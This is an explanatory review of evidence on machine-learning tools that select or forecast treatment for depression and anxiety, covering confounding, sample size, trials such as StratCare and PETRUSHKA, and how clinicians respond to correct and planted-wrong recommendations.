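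It is odd that the observed difference was so large. With so narrow a spread, the typical predicted difference in the outer half was probably about one point. The likely reason is that the two groups contained different kinds of patients. The published percentages imply roughly these numbers:

| Treatment the model favoured | Received CBT | Received counselling |
|---|---|---|
| CBT | 944 | about 260 |
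| Counselling | about 900 | 303 |

Because most patients received CBT whichever treatment the model recommended, three-quarters of those who got the recommended treatment were people for whom it recommended CBT. Most of those who did not get the recommended treatment were people for whom it recommended counselling. Patients recommended counselling had started with somewhat more severe depression, anxiety and impairment and were less likely to have a job, all of which predicted a worse result with either treatment. The comparison would therefore have shown some advantage for the recommended treatment even if both therapies had worked equally well for each patient. Comparing CBT with counselling separately in each row of the table would avoid this problem.

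### Confounding by indication

Even within a row, patients who received CBT may differ from those who received counselling, because someone chose each patient's treatment for a reason. If that reason also affects the outcome, it distorts the comparison between treatments. This is called confounding by indication.

Suppose 100 patients have identical questionnaire answers, and half are eager to do exercises between sessions. Whichever treatment they get, 60% of the eager patients and 40% of the others will recover. The clinician notices in conversation which patients are eager, and sends 40 of them and 10 of the others to CBT.

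| Treatment | Eager patients | Other patients | Recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBT | 40 | 10 | 28 of 50 (56%) |
| Counselling | 10 | 40 | 22 of 50 (44%) |

CBT appears to be 12 points better, although the choice of treatment makes no difference to anyone. A model trained on these records would recommend CBT to every patient with such answers. Testing the model on held-out patients would not reveal the mistake, because the same clinician assigned their treatments in the same way, so the patients who had received the recommended treatment would again do 12 points better.

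Researchers can adjust for reasons that appear in the records. In Delgadillo and Gonzalez Salas Duhne's data, people in CBT had more severe symptoms and were more likely to take antidepressants. For the test, the researchers therefore used the recorded information to estimate how likely each patient was to receive CBT (a propensity score), and paired each CBT patient with a counselling patient who had a similar score. This balances severity and medication, but it would not balance the eagerness in the example, because the records don't include it.

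Randomisation also balances unrecorded characteristics, apart from chance differences. If a coin decided the treatment, about 25 eager patients would enter each therapy, and about half of each group would recover. The index is therefore more reliable when it is based on a trial than on clinic records. Missing outcomes can still bias the comparison. DeRubeis and colleagues had to leave out 26 of the 180 patients in their trial for lack of final scores, and the people who drop out of CBT may differ from those who stop taking a drug.

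### Small differences, small samples

Trials have a different weakness, which is that they are usually too small to show who benefits more from which treatment. Suppose final PHQ-9 scores have a standard deviation of 7, roughly as they did in the 2022 analysis. In a trial of 200 patients divided equally between two treatments, the standard error of the average difference is

√(7²/100 + 7²/100) = 0.99 points

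To find out whether employment affects which treatment is better, researchers have to compare the treatment difference among people with jobs with the treatment difference among people without. Even if half the patients have jobs, that leaves four groups of 50, and the standard error is

√(4 × 7²/50) = 1.98 points

The 95% interval would extend almost four points in each direction. Reducing the standard error to one point would take about 800 patients for a single variable. The differences researchers are looking for may well be smaller than this. Two treatments may do equally well on average because large individual differences cancel out, or because most people do about as well with either. The tiny predicted differences in the 2022 analysis fit the second explanation better, although that model lacked detailed psychological information that might have revealed larger differences.

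With so little data, a model easily overfits, meaning that it learns chance patterns in its training patients that do not hold for other patients. Delgadillo and Gonzalez Salas Duhne also tried a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees and can pick up complicated combinations of variables. Its AUC averaged 0.58 in the test patients, about 0.29 lower than in the training patients. Some patients have a large index because the treatments really differ for them, and others because overfitting has made the model wrong about them.

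How well a model identifies the better treatment for a patient can depend heavily on the data it uses. *Applying precision methods to treatment selection for moderate severe depression* built two models using 255 patients from the PRaCTICED trial, which randomised patients with moderate or severe depression to CBT or person-centred experiential therapy. One model used all the available variables, and the other used only those that NHS Talking Therapies routinely collects. Patients who had received the treatment the full model recommended did considerably better than those who had not, both at six months (d = 0.65) and at 12 months (d = 0.85). With the routine model, the difference was small and not significant, both in the trial (d = 0.19) and in outside data (d = 0.21, interval from about 0 to 0.43). It was larger for the patients with the strongest match to one treatment (d = 0.38).

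Only the routine model had the outside test, so the full model's better figures could come from its extra information, from overfitting or from both. Clinicians would also have to collect information they do not routinely record before a service could use the full model.

### Models in new clinics

A model can also lose accuracy in a clinic with different patients or therapists, and most developers never measure the loss. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Personalized Medicine With Software* cites a review of 584 studies that developed prediction models in psychiatry. Only 4.6% of the studies had properly tested their models on outside data.

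*Prediction of Treatment Benefit With Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression* (2026) used three outside samples to test a model that predicts how much an individual gains from iCBT. In most of the samples, the model could not reliably distinguish patients with a high benefit from those with a low one. Even the quarter of patients with the lowest predicted benefit improved substantially, and offering iCBT only to patients the model selected was mostly worse than offering it to everyone.

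LoParo, Dunlop and colleagues (2025) report a more encouraging result in *Prediction of individual patient outcomes to psychotherapy vs medication for major depression*. Patients who had received the treatment recommended by the researchers' tool had less severe depression and were more likely to reach remission, and the researchers validated the tool in an independent sample. Psychotherapy and medication differ more from each other than two talking therapies do, which may make it easier to identify patients who do better with one of them. DeRubeis and colleagues gave the same reason for expecting prescriptive variables in their trial.

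Pooling trials would help with both sample size and outside testing. The protocol *Developing a multivariable prediction model to support personalized selection* describes a plan to combine individual patients' data from trials of five depression treatments. The researchers will fit the model repeatedly, each time leaving out one trial and testing the model on it. Their standard is that following the model should benefit patients by more than the average difference between the treatments. Otherwise a clinic could do as well by giving everyone the treatment that is better on average.

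### Forecasting who will improve

Predicting whether a patient will improve is easier than predicting which treatment will help more, because each patient's record shows whether they improved but not how they would have done with another treatment. Predictions of improvement can also remain accurate at organisations other than the one where the model was trained. In *Predicting Undesired Treatment Outcomes With Machine Learning in Mental Health Care*, which covered 6,452 patients at three Dutch organisations, the AUC was between 0.77 and 0.80 whether the researchers tested a model at the organisation where it was trained or at the other two.

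*Prediction of Clinically Meaningful Improvement After Internet-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* used data from 1,790 Swedish patients whom one clinic had treated for depression, panic disorder or social anxiety disorder. The researchers built models from questionnaires, interviews and national registers of health care, prescriptions and income, and tested them on the most recent fifth of the patients. The best model had an AUC of 0.749, and a simpler one that used only what patients had reported at screening reached 0.695. The researchers also calculated 293 genetic scores, each of which adds up many small genetic influences on a trait. A model using only these scores had an AUC of 0.512, barely better than chance, and adding the genetic predictions to the other information did not improve the predictions.

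The strongest predictor was a diagnosis of panic disorder. Of the patients treated for panic disorder, 81% improved, compared with 58% of those treated for depression. This does not mean that somebody like John, who has both problems, should start with the panic programme, because the two groups were different patients and the researchers measured improvement on a different scale for each disorder. John could count as improved in the panic programme because he had fewer attacks, even if his mood was as low as before.

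*Machine Learning Model for Response to Internet-Delivered CBT vs Antidepressant Medication* describes a model that predicts the change in depression over the first four weeks of internet-delivered CBT (iCBT). The model was hardly specific to that treatment. It explained 18.8% of the variation among iCBT patients whose data were not used to train it, and 17.9% among people taking antidepressants. Its main predictors included initial depression severity and the patient's expectations of treatment, which could plausibly matter for either treatment.

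Some of the patients were receiving both treatments, which could have hidden a difference, so the researchers retrained the model on 181 people who had received only iCBT. It then explained 19.3% of the variation for iCBT and 10.8% among 71 people taking only antidepressants. These forecasts were more specific, but they still do not identify who should have iCBT, because a model can be more accurate for one treatment without showing which treatment would help a patient more. That would also require a prediction for antidepressants, and preferably randomised patients. Trinity College Dublin's *Machine learning could help predict how people with depression respond to treatment* (2026) nevertheless presents the model as a way to predict who is more likely to improve with digital CBT than with medication.

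Forecasts improve once treatment has begun. Hentati Isacsson, Ben Abdesslem and colleagues (2024), in *Methodological choices and clinical usefulness for machine learning predictions of outcome*, compared many models on 6,695 iCBT patients in Stockholm. The best model's balanced accuracy was 72.6% just before treatment and 80.7% in week four, when it could use weekly symptom scores and patients' activity in the programme. A simple regression using only age, gender and symptom scores reached 77.8% in week four. These figures are somewhat too high because the researchers filled in missing outcomes for 15% of patients. Without that step, the best model reached 76%. A forecast in week four comes too late for choosing John's first programme, but it could prompt his therapist to adjust the treatment before it ends.

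### Clinicians' own forecasts

A forecasting model is useful mainly if it adds something to the clinician's own expectations. Pontén, Flygare and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison between clinician and machine learning prediction in a randomized controlled trial*, compared clinicians' predictions with a model's for 138 adolescents who injured themselves without meaning to die and who all received an internet-delivered therapy for managing emotions. A clinician met each patient before treatment and then predicted whether the self-injury would have stopped one month after the therapy ended. A random forest predicted the same outcome from the information available to the clinicians.

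The clinicians were right 63% of the time and the random forest 67%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both did better than predicting that everyone would stop, which was right 49% of the time. Adding the clinicians' predictions to the model did not make it more accurate.

The clinicians and the random forest made different mistakes. The clinicians correctly identified 74% of the patients who stopped injuring themselves but only 52% of those who continued, while the random forest identified 61% and 72%, respectively. The clinicians were also optimistic, expecting 98% of their patients to improve at least somewhat. Pontén and colleagues had planned to compare predictions of overall improvement too, but dropped this comparison partly because the clinicians had predicted improvement for almost everyone. The random forest might be more useful for finding patients who need extra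 help than its small lead in accuracy suggests, but a sample of this size leaves considerable uncertainty. The Swedish iCBT study supports statistical forecasts somewhat more strongly. Its best models were more accurate than therapists at the same clinic had been in an earlier study.

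## Do patients recover more often when clinicians are given a recommendation?

A benefit model that does well on old records may change nothing in a clinic, because clinicians may ignore it or already choose similar treatments. In StratCare, a trial in four English services, the share of patients who improved was about seven percentage points higher when clinicians saw recommendations. Those patients also received more intensive therapy, which may explain the gain. Two other trials gave therapists advice or forecasts during treatment and found no overall benefit. Nobody appears to have tested whether a clinician-choice model for depression, panic disorder, social phobia or specific phobia improves patients' outcomes.

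### What a trial has to compare

A trial has to compare randomly assigned groups of patients, one whose clinicians receive recommendations and one whose clinicians do not. Clinicians in both groups should collect the same information, because asking extra questions might improve their decisions even without a recommendation.

The main analysis should also count every patient in the group to which chance assigned them, including those whose clinicians overrode the recommendation. This is called an intention-to-treat analysis. It measures what a service would gain by introducing the software, which depends partly on how often clinicians follow it:

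difference between the groups = share of patients whose treatment changes × average gain for those patients

Suppose that 60 of 100 patients would get the recommended treatment anyway, and that clinicians follow the recommendation for half of the other 40, so only 20 treatments change. If each change raises the chance of recovery by 20 percentage points, four more patients recover. The trial then shows a difference of only four percentage points, even though the benefit to those 20 patients is large.

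If patients are randomised one by one, a clinician who has seen the software's recommendations for some patients may apply the same reasoning to the others. Researchers therefore often run a cluster trial, which randomises clinicians or whole clinics. This makes the results somewhat less precise, since patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes. Clinicians may also know which group they are in when they enrol patients, which can affect whom they enrol.

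### StratCare

*Stratified Care vs Stepped Care for Depression* (Delgadillo, Ali and colleagues, 2021) randomised 30 clinicians at four NHS Talking Therapies services in northern England to two groups of 15. Both groups assessed new patients by telephone, for about 40 minutes on average, and entered the same information into a computer program. One group saw the program's recommendation of low- or high-intensity therapy and discussed it with the patient before clinician and patient decided together. The other group saw no recommendation and followed the usual rules of stepped care. A different clinician then treated the patient.

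StratCare estimates a patient's chance of improvement from questionnaires on depression, anxiety, daily functioning and personality, together with employment and ethnicity. It classifies patients with a poor prognosis as "complex" and recommends high-intensity therapy for them. It recommends low-intensity therapy for "standard" patients, unless national guidelines recommend high-intensity therapy for their disorder, as they do for social anxiety disorder. The model was trained on outcomes, but it forecasts improvement and is not strictly a benefit model.

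Low-intensity treatment consisted of up to eight half-hour sessions, and high-intensity therapy of up to 20 one-hour sessions.

The trial included 951 patients, 583 of them in the StratCare group. The main analysis covered the 802 whose PHQ-9 score was at least 10 at the start. Patients counted as improved if their score fell by at least six points and ended below 10.

| Outcome | StratCare | Stepped care | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
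|---|---|---|---|
| Depression improved | 264 of 505 (52.3%) | 134 of 297 (45.1%) | 1.40 (1.04–1.87) |
| – standard patients | 201 of 345 (58.3%) | 112 of 232 (48.3%) | 1.50 (1.07–2.09) |
| – complex patients | 63 of 160 (39.4%) | 22 of 65 (33.8%) | 1.28 (0.70–2.35) |
| Anxiety improved | 266 of 538 (49.4%) | 151 of 327 (46.2%) | 1.19 (0.90–1.57) |
| Recovered by the service's own standard | 276 of 573 (48.2%) | 152 of 348 (43.7%) | 1.33 (1.01–1.75) |

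The difference of 7.2 percentage points in the first row means one additional improved patient for every 14 whose clinicians used StratCare. The 95% interval for this difference, calculated directly from the percentages, runs from almost zero to 14 points. Treatment cost about £105 more per patient with StratCare.

Clinicians who saw StratCare's recommendation followed it for 523 of 583 patients (89.7%). Clinicians in the stepped care group did not see a recommendation, but 63.3% of their decisions matched what StratCare would have recommended. Kappa was 0.81 with recommendations and 0.22 in the stepped care group. The recommendations therefore seem to have changed the treatment of roughly a quarter of patients.

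The two groups were less similar than randomisation should make them. Clinicians with StratCare enrolled an average of 39 patients each, while the others enrolled 25. Delgadillo and colleagues explain that decisions in stepped care sometimes took longer because clinicians had to consult colleagues or supervisors. But the StratCare patients were also more depressed at the start (an average PHQ-9 score of 16.1, compared with 14.5) and more often unemployed (22.5%, compared with 15.2%). These differences probably worked against StratCare, and the odds ratios adjust for the starting score. However, the differences still suggest that the two sets of clinicians enrolled somewhat different patients, who may also have differed in unrecorded ways.

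The trial also excluded patients who attended no treatment sessions. High-intensity therapy has longer waiting lists, so some less motivated patients in the StratCare group may have given up while waiting. If so, the remaining patients would have done better on average even if the recommendations had no effect.

Delgadillo and colleagues measured depression at each patient's last session, which on average came later in the StratCare group. Some of those patients may simply have had more time to get better. The trial also cannot show whether the improvement lasted.

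The interval in the main result may be too narrow as well. The researchers first adjusted for similarities between patients of the same clinician, then dropped the adjustment because the similarities were not statistically significant (p = 0.11). With only 30 clinicians, a test can easily miss similarities large enough to affect the interval. The interval starts at 1.04, so a slightly wider one could include 1, which would mean no effect.

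### Better matching or more therapy?

By the end of the trial, 56.9% of the StratCare group had received high-intensity therapy, compared with 29.1% of the stepped care group. Delgadillo and colleagues acknowledge that this difference, rather than a better match between patients and treatments, may explain the result.

The results for standard and complex patients add to the doubt. The researchers had expected complex patients to benefit most, because StratCare sends them straight to high-intensity therapy, but the improvement was statistically significant only among standard patients. Standard patients may not have benefited more, since there were only 225 complex patients and the difference between the two odds ratios could easily be due to chance. Still, it is odd that standard patients benefited at all if the program mostly recommended what they would have received in stepped care.

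Judging by the published numbers, standard patients were more likely to start with high-intensity therapy in the StratCare group than in the stepped care group. In the StratCare group, 286 patients went straight to high-intensity therapy. At most 160 of them were complex, so at least 126 of the 423 standard patients (30%) started there. In the stepped care group, at most 79 of 303 standard patients (26%) did, and fewer if any complex patients also started there. Clinicians overrode only 60 recommendations, so for at least 66 of the 126 the program must have recommended high-intensity therapy under its guideline rules, which a checklist could apply without machine learning.

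The effect also seems too large. The share of patients who received high-intensity therapy rose by 28 percentage points, and the share who improved rose by seven. If the extra therapy caused the whole gain, moving a patient from low- to high-intensity therapy would have to raise the chance of improvement by about 26 points. That is a large difference between two levels of treatment that often use the same methods, so part of the seven-point gain may be due to chance.

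A third group could show whether the benefit came from better matching or from more high-intensity therapy. It would receive as much high-intensity therapy as the StratCare group, but the patients who got it would be chosen at random. The answer matters to a service with a fixed number of therapists because better matching would help more patients with the same staff, whereas providing more high-intensity therapy would require hiring.

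A clinician who reviewed the trial for the National Elf Service, a blog on mental health research, pointed out that the trial also treats all high-intensity therapies as one. The analysis would therefore not show any effect on outcome of giving CBT to a patient who wanted counselling. The reviewer was impressed by how rarely unaided decisions matched the algorithm, and wondered whether services need a more consistent way of deciding. Clinicians were following the stepped care guidelines, so their low agreement with StratCare does not in itself show that they were wrong.

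### Advice on how to conduct CBT

The Trier Treatment Navigator, developed at a university outpatient clinic in Germany, helps therapists decide how to conduct CBT. For the first ten sessions, it recommends focusing on solving the patient's problems, on motivation, or on a mixture of the two, based on how well each strategy worked for the most similar earlier patients in the clinic's records. The records used in the trial covered 1,234 patients. After the fourth session, the program also warns the therapist if symptoms are worse than expected and suggests exercises and other material.

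Lutz, Deisenhofer and colleagues (2021), in *Prospective evaluation of a clinical decision support system in psychological therapy*, randomised 538 therapist-patient pairs. Therapists had access to the system in 335 pairs but not in the other 203. The system's feedback had no main effect on patients' outcomes.

The researchers also report an effect size of about 0.3 when therapists followed the recommended strategy. Confounding by indication can distort this figure, because therapists decided whether to follow the advice. If they set it aside mainly for patients in a crisis, who tend to do worse anyway, the advice would appear to help even if it had no effect.

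Ten sessions also give a therapist time to see whether a strategy is working. If therapists abandon the recommended strategy when a patient fails to improve, those poor results will count as cases where the therapist "did not follow" the recommendation.

The trial found no main effect of feedback, but it may have missed some of the benefit. The same therapists treated patients in both groups, as Lutz and colleagues explain in their 2023 overview, so a therapist who learned something useful from the system could also apply it to patients in the comparison group. Therapists' attitudes to the feedback and their confidence in using it predicted outcomes, and the researchers conclude that such systems help only when a clinic introduces them well. That may be right, but the trial did not randomise clinics to good and bad introductions. The overview presents the 0.3 without mentioning that feedback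 had no main effect, which makes the trial look more positive than it was.

### Forecasts for iCBT therapists

Reporting patients' symptom scores to their therapists seems to help a little. Lutz and colleagues cite meta-analyses that found an average effect of d = 0.14 to 0.15, and of 0.17 to 0.29 for patients at risk of a poor result. A more accurate forecast might help more.

Hisler, Young and colleagues (2024), in *Incorporating a deep-learning client outcome prediction tool as feedback*, tested whether more clients recover when therapists see a forecast of each client's outcome. The study took place at an NHS Talking Therapies service in Berkshire. The researchers work for Amwell, the company behind the SilverCloud iCBT platform that the service uses. Their model, trained on 45,876 earlier clients, predicts whether a client's depression or anxiety will improve reliably by the end of an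 eight-week programme. It was 83.9% accurate in earlier tests. Therapists saw the forecast as one of five phrases, from "very unlikely to improve" to "very likely to improve".

The researchers randomised 55 therapists, of whom 51 had eligible clients in the final analysis. The paper's abstract mentions 2,394 clients, but only 1,034 could receive a forecast, which required a high enough starting score and at least three completed questionnaires. PHQ-9 scores fell by about half a point a week in both groups. The tool changed the weekly fall by only 0.03 points, or about a quarter of a point over eight weeks, which was not statistically significant. The tool did not affect anxiety either. The researchers calculated that the trial had an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as d = 0.16, so a large overall benefit is unlikely.

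Clients whose therapists had the tool completed about 14 more activities on the platform, a small but statistically significant increase. This did not noticeably improve their symptoms.

Hisler and colleagues also looked separately at the 63% of clients whose first forecast was poor. With the tool, these clients were an estimated 5% more likely to have a reliable improvement in depression. The finding is plausible because extra attention should help this group most. But the analysis was exploratory, and the same comparison showed no benefit for anxiety or for average depression scores. If the tool has no effect, the chance that at least one of four such comparisons looks significant can be close to one in five.

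The trial provides little evidence about choosing a treatment. A forecast appeared only after the third questionnaire, when someone like John would already be in a programme, and it included no advice on what to do next, so therapists had no recommendation to follow or override. They communicated with clients mainly through short written messages every 10 to 14 days, which may have given them little opportunity to act on a bad forecast.

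### PETRUSHKA and the choice of antidepressant

The strongest recent result concerns PETRUSHKA, a web-based tool from the University of Oxford that ranks antidepressants for an individual patient. *Personalising Antidepressant Treatment for Unipolar Depression* describes how it combines models built on clinical trials and health records with the preferences of patient and clinician, especially about side effects. They use the tool together during a consultation, and this takes about three minutes, according to the University of Oxford's *Digital tool that personalises antidepressant treatment significantly improves outcomes* (2026).

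In *A Decision-Support System to Personalize Antidepressant Treatment in Major Depressive Disorder*, Cipriani, Fernandes and colleagues randomised 540 patients at 47 sites in Brazil, Canada and the UK to usual care or to treatment chosen with the PETRUSHKA decision-support tool. The main outcome was whether patients stopped taking the prescribed drug within eight weeks. In the PETRUSHKA group 17% stopped, compared with 27% in usual care (relative risk 0.62, 95% interval 0.44 to 0.88).

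Symptoms did not differ between the groups at eight weeks. At 24 weeks, the average PHQ-9 score was 1.92 points lower with PETRUSHKA (interval 0.78 to 3.06), but only 129 patients in each group provided a score, about half of those who had started. If patients who were doing badly were more likely to have missing scores in one group than the other, the difference could be misleading. Patients and doctors also knew whether they had used the tool, which might have encouraged some patients to keep taking their tablets. Cipriani and colleagues say that the missing data and lack of blinding limit the validity of their results.

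As in StratCare, the effect of individual matching is hard to separate from that of a general change in treatment. Psychiatric Times' *Antidepressant Treatment Personalized by Preference, Not Pharmacogenomics* (2026) reports that doctors using PETRUSHKA most often prescribed mirtazapine, escitalopram and vortioxetine, while those in usual care preferred sertraline, citalopram and fluoxetine. If patients tolerate the first three drugs better on average, prescribing them more often might achieve part of the benefit without individual matching.

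The same article reports that PETRUSHKA helped in primary care but made no significant difference for patients of psychiatrists, perhaps because psychiatrists know the newer drugs better. The evidence for this contrast is weak, because subtracting the primary care patients from the totals leaves only 33 others. Of these, 5 of the 15 with PETRUSHKA stopped their drug, compared with 3 of the 18 without it.

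The University of Oxford describes the trial as the first to show that a clinical prediction tool in mental health is effective. StratCare's positive result came out more than four years earlier, so the claim is correct only if StratCare does not count as such evidence.

PETRUSHKA makes it more plausible that a short tool used by clinician and patient together can affect whether people stay in psychological treatment. It also suggests that asking what a patient wants to avoid is worth the time. A therapy tool could ask John how he feels about exercises between sessions, or about writing to a therapist instead of talking to one. But side effects differ sharply and predictably between drugs, and there may be far fewer such differences between therapies for a model to use. StratCare did not reduce dropout, which was 31% in both groups.

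### Two unfinished trials

TherapyMatch-D is the first prospective test of the model that Delgadillo and Gonzalez Salas Duhne built to choose between CBT and counselling. Its June 2026 protocol, *A pilot cluster randomised controlled trial of psychological treatment selection for depression* (Gonzalez Salas Duhne, Delgadillo and colleagues, 2026), describes a plan to randomise six to ten Talking Therapies sites. Therapists at all sites will enter patients' details into the program. At half the sites, it will recommend CBT or counselling if it predicts a clear difference between them for that patient. The therapist and patient can still choose the other treatment, in which case the therapist will record why.

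ISRCTN's *TherapyMatch-D* (2023), the trial's entry in a public registry, lists no results. Enrolment closed on 31 May 2026, and the researchers expect to finish the trial in February 2028. They have lowered the enrolment target from 432 patients to 376, or 188 in each group.

The main analysis will include only the patients for whom the program predicts a difference, about 30% of the total, or about 60 per group. Unlike an analysis of therapists who followed advice, this restriction is fair, because the program selects patients the same way in both groups before treatment starts. But it makes the trial very small. If about half the patients improve, the 95% confidence interval for the difference will extend about 18 percentage points in each direction, and further once the analysis accounts for similarities between patients at the same site.

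In the old records, 62.5% of patients who had received the recommended treatment improved, compared with 54% of all patients with a recommendation. Even if everyone followed the recommendations and the trial showed the same difference, the gain would be about nine percentage points. Detecting it reliably would take around 480 patients with a recommendation in each group, which means about 3,000 patients in all. Gonzalez Salas Duhne and colleagues call the trial a pilot and do not plan to test a hypothesis. A disappointing result in 2028 would not show that the model is useless, and a good result would mainly justify a larger trial.

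StratCare's developers are also running a larger trial of the program. TrialX's listing *StratCare Trial 2*, dated 1 August 2026, describes the trial as still recruiting, with a target of 1,252 patients from 16 services. The researchers randomise teams of clinicians, so colleagues are in the same group. All patients start with a PHQ-9 score of at least 10. Clinicians and patients may reject the recommendation, and the program records their reason.

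The main outcome is depression 12 months after enrolment, with further measurements at six and 18 months. This avoids the first trial's problem of measuring the two groups at different times. It is also a harder test for StratCare, because by 12 months many stepped care patients who did not improve at first will have had the chance to move on to high-intensity therapy. StratCare will look better only if starting with the right intensity has a lasting advantage. The trial still has no group that receives the same amount of high-intensity therapy without individual matching, so a positive result would not show whether the benefit came from the matching or from more high-intensity therapy.

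### Clinician-choice models remain untested

None of these trials tested a model trained to reproduce clinicians' choices. Gonzalez Salas Duhne and colleagues describe StratCare as the only multisite cluster trial so far in which a data-driven model selected psychological treatment. No trial appears to show whether patients recover more or less often when a psychologist sees a suggestion from PrISM or the Danish Bayesian network.

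StratCare's result is not evidence that clinician-choice models would help patients. A model that perfectly copied the decisions of clinicians in the stepped care group would have agreed with them every time and left the improvement rate at 45%. Those clinicians started 78.5% of patients on low-intensity treatment, so a program that recommended it to everyone would have agreed with them 78.5% of the time. StratCare would have agreed with them for only 63% of patients. A developer choosing among the three by agreement would have ranked it last, even though the patients whose clinicians used it did better.

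StratCare's recommendations could differ from normal practice in useful ways because its model was trained on patient outcomes and its rules came from treatment guidelines, whereas PrISM was trained only on psychologists' choices. When PrISM's recommendation differs from a psychologist's choice, the psychologist might sometimes have made a mistake, but a trial of StratCare cannot show how often this happens.

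A positive trial of one model does not validate others, even those also trained on outcomes. StratCare recommends how intensive John's therapy should be, so its success is little evidence that TherapyMatch-D can choose correctly between CBT and counselling for him. Internetpsykiatrien's four programmes are all iCBT of similar intensity, so none of them provides the extra therapy that may explain StratCare's success.

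A trial of PrISM would also have to be very large. PrISM's first suggestion differed from the psychologists' choice for 22.5% of patients. If psychologists switched to PrISM's suggestion in half of those cases, and each switch raised the patient's chance of recovery by 10 percentage points, a generous assumption, the clinic's overall recovery rate would rise by about 1.1 points. Detecting that rise would take roughly 62,000 patients. Internetpsykiatrien offered treatment to 1,845 people in 2025, so at that rate the trial would take more than thirty years.

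In a more practical design, every psychologist would record a choice before seeing whether PrISM's suggestion matched it. The researchers would then randomise only the patients for whom the two differed, and show the suggestion for half of them. Under the same assumptions, about 3,100 such patients would be enough, but reaching that number would still take the clinic seven to eight years. The researchers would also need to use the same outcome measure for all four programmes. Otherwise, a suggestion that moved John from one programme to another would also change how his outcome was measured.

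## How do clinicians respond to a recommendation?

Suppose that a psychologist working alone would choose the right treatment for 75 of 100 patients, and that a model would choose it for 80. They make some of their mistakes about different people:

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologist right | 63 | 12 | 75 |
| Psychologist wrong | 17 | 8 | 25 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

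If the psychologist always follows the model, 80 patients get the right treatment. If she follows it in a random half of their disagreements, the total falls to 77.5 (63 + 8.5 + 6), and the clinic would do better using the model alone. If she can always tell when the model is right, the total rises to 92 (63 + 17 + 12).

The case for letting a person decide therefore rests largely on appropriate reliance, the skill of following the model when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. How often the clinician follows the model is a poor measure of this skill. Suppose she gives up her own choice for the model's in 15 cases. If the model is right in 12 of them and she was right in the other 3, she ends with 84 correct choices (63 where both were right, 12 where she was right to switch and 9 where she was right to keep her own choice). If the model is right in 9 and she was right in the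 other 6, she ends with 78. Clinicians followed StratCare's recommendations at a high rate, but that does not show whether they overrode the right ones.

Experiments suggest that clinicians have some of this skill, but less than a clinic would need to get near 92. Testing it requires knowing which choice was right, and nobody knows that for a real patient like John because he can start only one programme. Researchers therefore mostly use written cases or images and deliberately include some wrong advice.

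### Antidepressant choices with planted errors

*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) describes the experiment closest to choosing a therapy. In it, 220 US clinicians, 195 of them psychiatrists, chose antidepressants for fictional patients who had already tried one drug without success. Five specialists had rated 24 drugs for each patient as a best choice (1 point), a fair one (0.5) or a worst one (0). A clinician's score for a case was the specialists' most common rating of the drug the clinician chose.

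Each clinician decided 17 cases, five without help and 12 with a recommendation that supposedly came from a machine-learning model. The researchers had written the recommendations themselves and made eight correct and four wrong. A clinician who accepted all 12 would have had an average score of 0.667.

| Recommendation | Average score (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.357 (0.333–0.381) |
| Correct | 0.384 (0.365–0.403) |
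| Wrong | 0.299 (0.275–0.322) |

Correct recommendations raised clinicians' scores by 0.027, which was not statistically significant, while wrong ones lowered them by 0.058, a significant drop. There were twice as many correct recommendations as wrong ones, so the effects nearly cancelled out, and clinicians scored 0.356 with the model's help and 0.357 without it. With effects of this size, a model would have to be right about 68% of the time to avoid lowering the average score (0.027 × 0.68 ≈ 0.058 × 0.32).

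The clinicians ignored most of the correct recommendations and followed some of the wrong ones. Their low overall scores are less worrying than they look, because their choices were scored by agreement with five specialists from the northeastern United States, and a psychiatrist who preferred another defensible drug lost points. But the scoring was the same with and without advice, so it can't explain why wrong recommendations lowered the scores.

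The experiment also gave clinicians little help in spotting the errors. Correct and incorrect top recommendations alike came with a predicted 70% to 80% chance that the patient would stay on the drug for at least three months. The researchers labelled each recommendation as coming from a different model, so clinicians could not learn from experience how reliable any one model was. However, the screen listed four reasonable alternatives below even a wrong recommendation, so a clinician who doubted the first drug could have picked one of those.

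### What the explanations did

Jacobs and colleagues also varied the explanation. Some recommendations had no explanation, and some had a placebo explanation stating only that the recommendation was based on the patient's diagnostic codes. Others listed four features of the patient's history that had supposedly contributed to the prediction, and others gave prescribing rules, such as favouring a sedating drug for a patient with insomnia.

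| Explanation | Score with correct advice | Score with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Patient's features | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

The type of explanation made no significant difference when the advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, clinicians scored significantly below their unaided score of 0.357 only with the list of features. The intervals for the four versions overlap, so the experiment does not show that a list of features is worse than no explanation, but it does give reason to doubt that the list protects clinicians from a bad recommendation.

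One possible reason is that the features are true of the patient. A clinician who reads that a recommendation took account of a patient's insomnia can confirm the insomnia, and may feel that this confirms the recommendation too. A prescribing rule, by contrast, makes a claim about treatment, which a psychiatrist can compare with what she knows. PrISM's explanations mostly list patient features. If PrISM suggested the panic programme for John and listed his high panic score as the main reason, the score would be correct even if another programme were a better place to start.

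The clinicians' own ratings showed little sign of this. On a five-point scale, their average confidence was 3.67 without advice, 3.65 with correct advice and 3.62 with wrong advice. They rated wrong recommendations as slightly less helpful than correct ones (3.40 compared with 3.52), but the type of explanation had no significant effect on that rating.

Clinicians' opinions of the recommendations could even contradict their choices. Those who knew more about machine learning tended to find the recommendations more helpful, yet clinicians who called themselves extremely familiar with it chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, compared with 34% among those who were not familiar with it at all. A clinic would therefore learn very little about how its staff used a tool by asking whether they found it useful.

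### Automation bias

The harm from wrong advice is an example of automation bias, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, a review, distinguishes two kinds of error. In a commission error, the clinician follows wrong advice despite having information against it. John might tell his psychologist that his low mood began years before the panic attacks, and she might still choose the panic programme because the model recommended it. In an omission error, she fails to act because the software did not prompt her. She might not ask about suicidal thoughts because PrISM gave no warning, even though it has no function for giving one.

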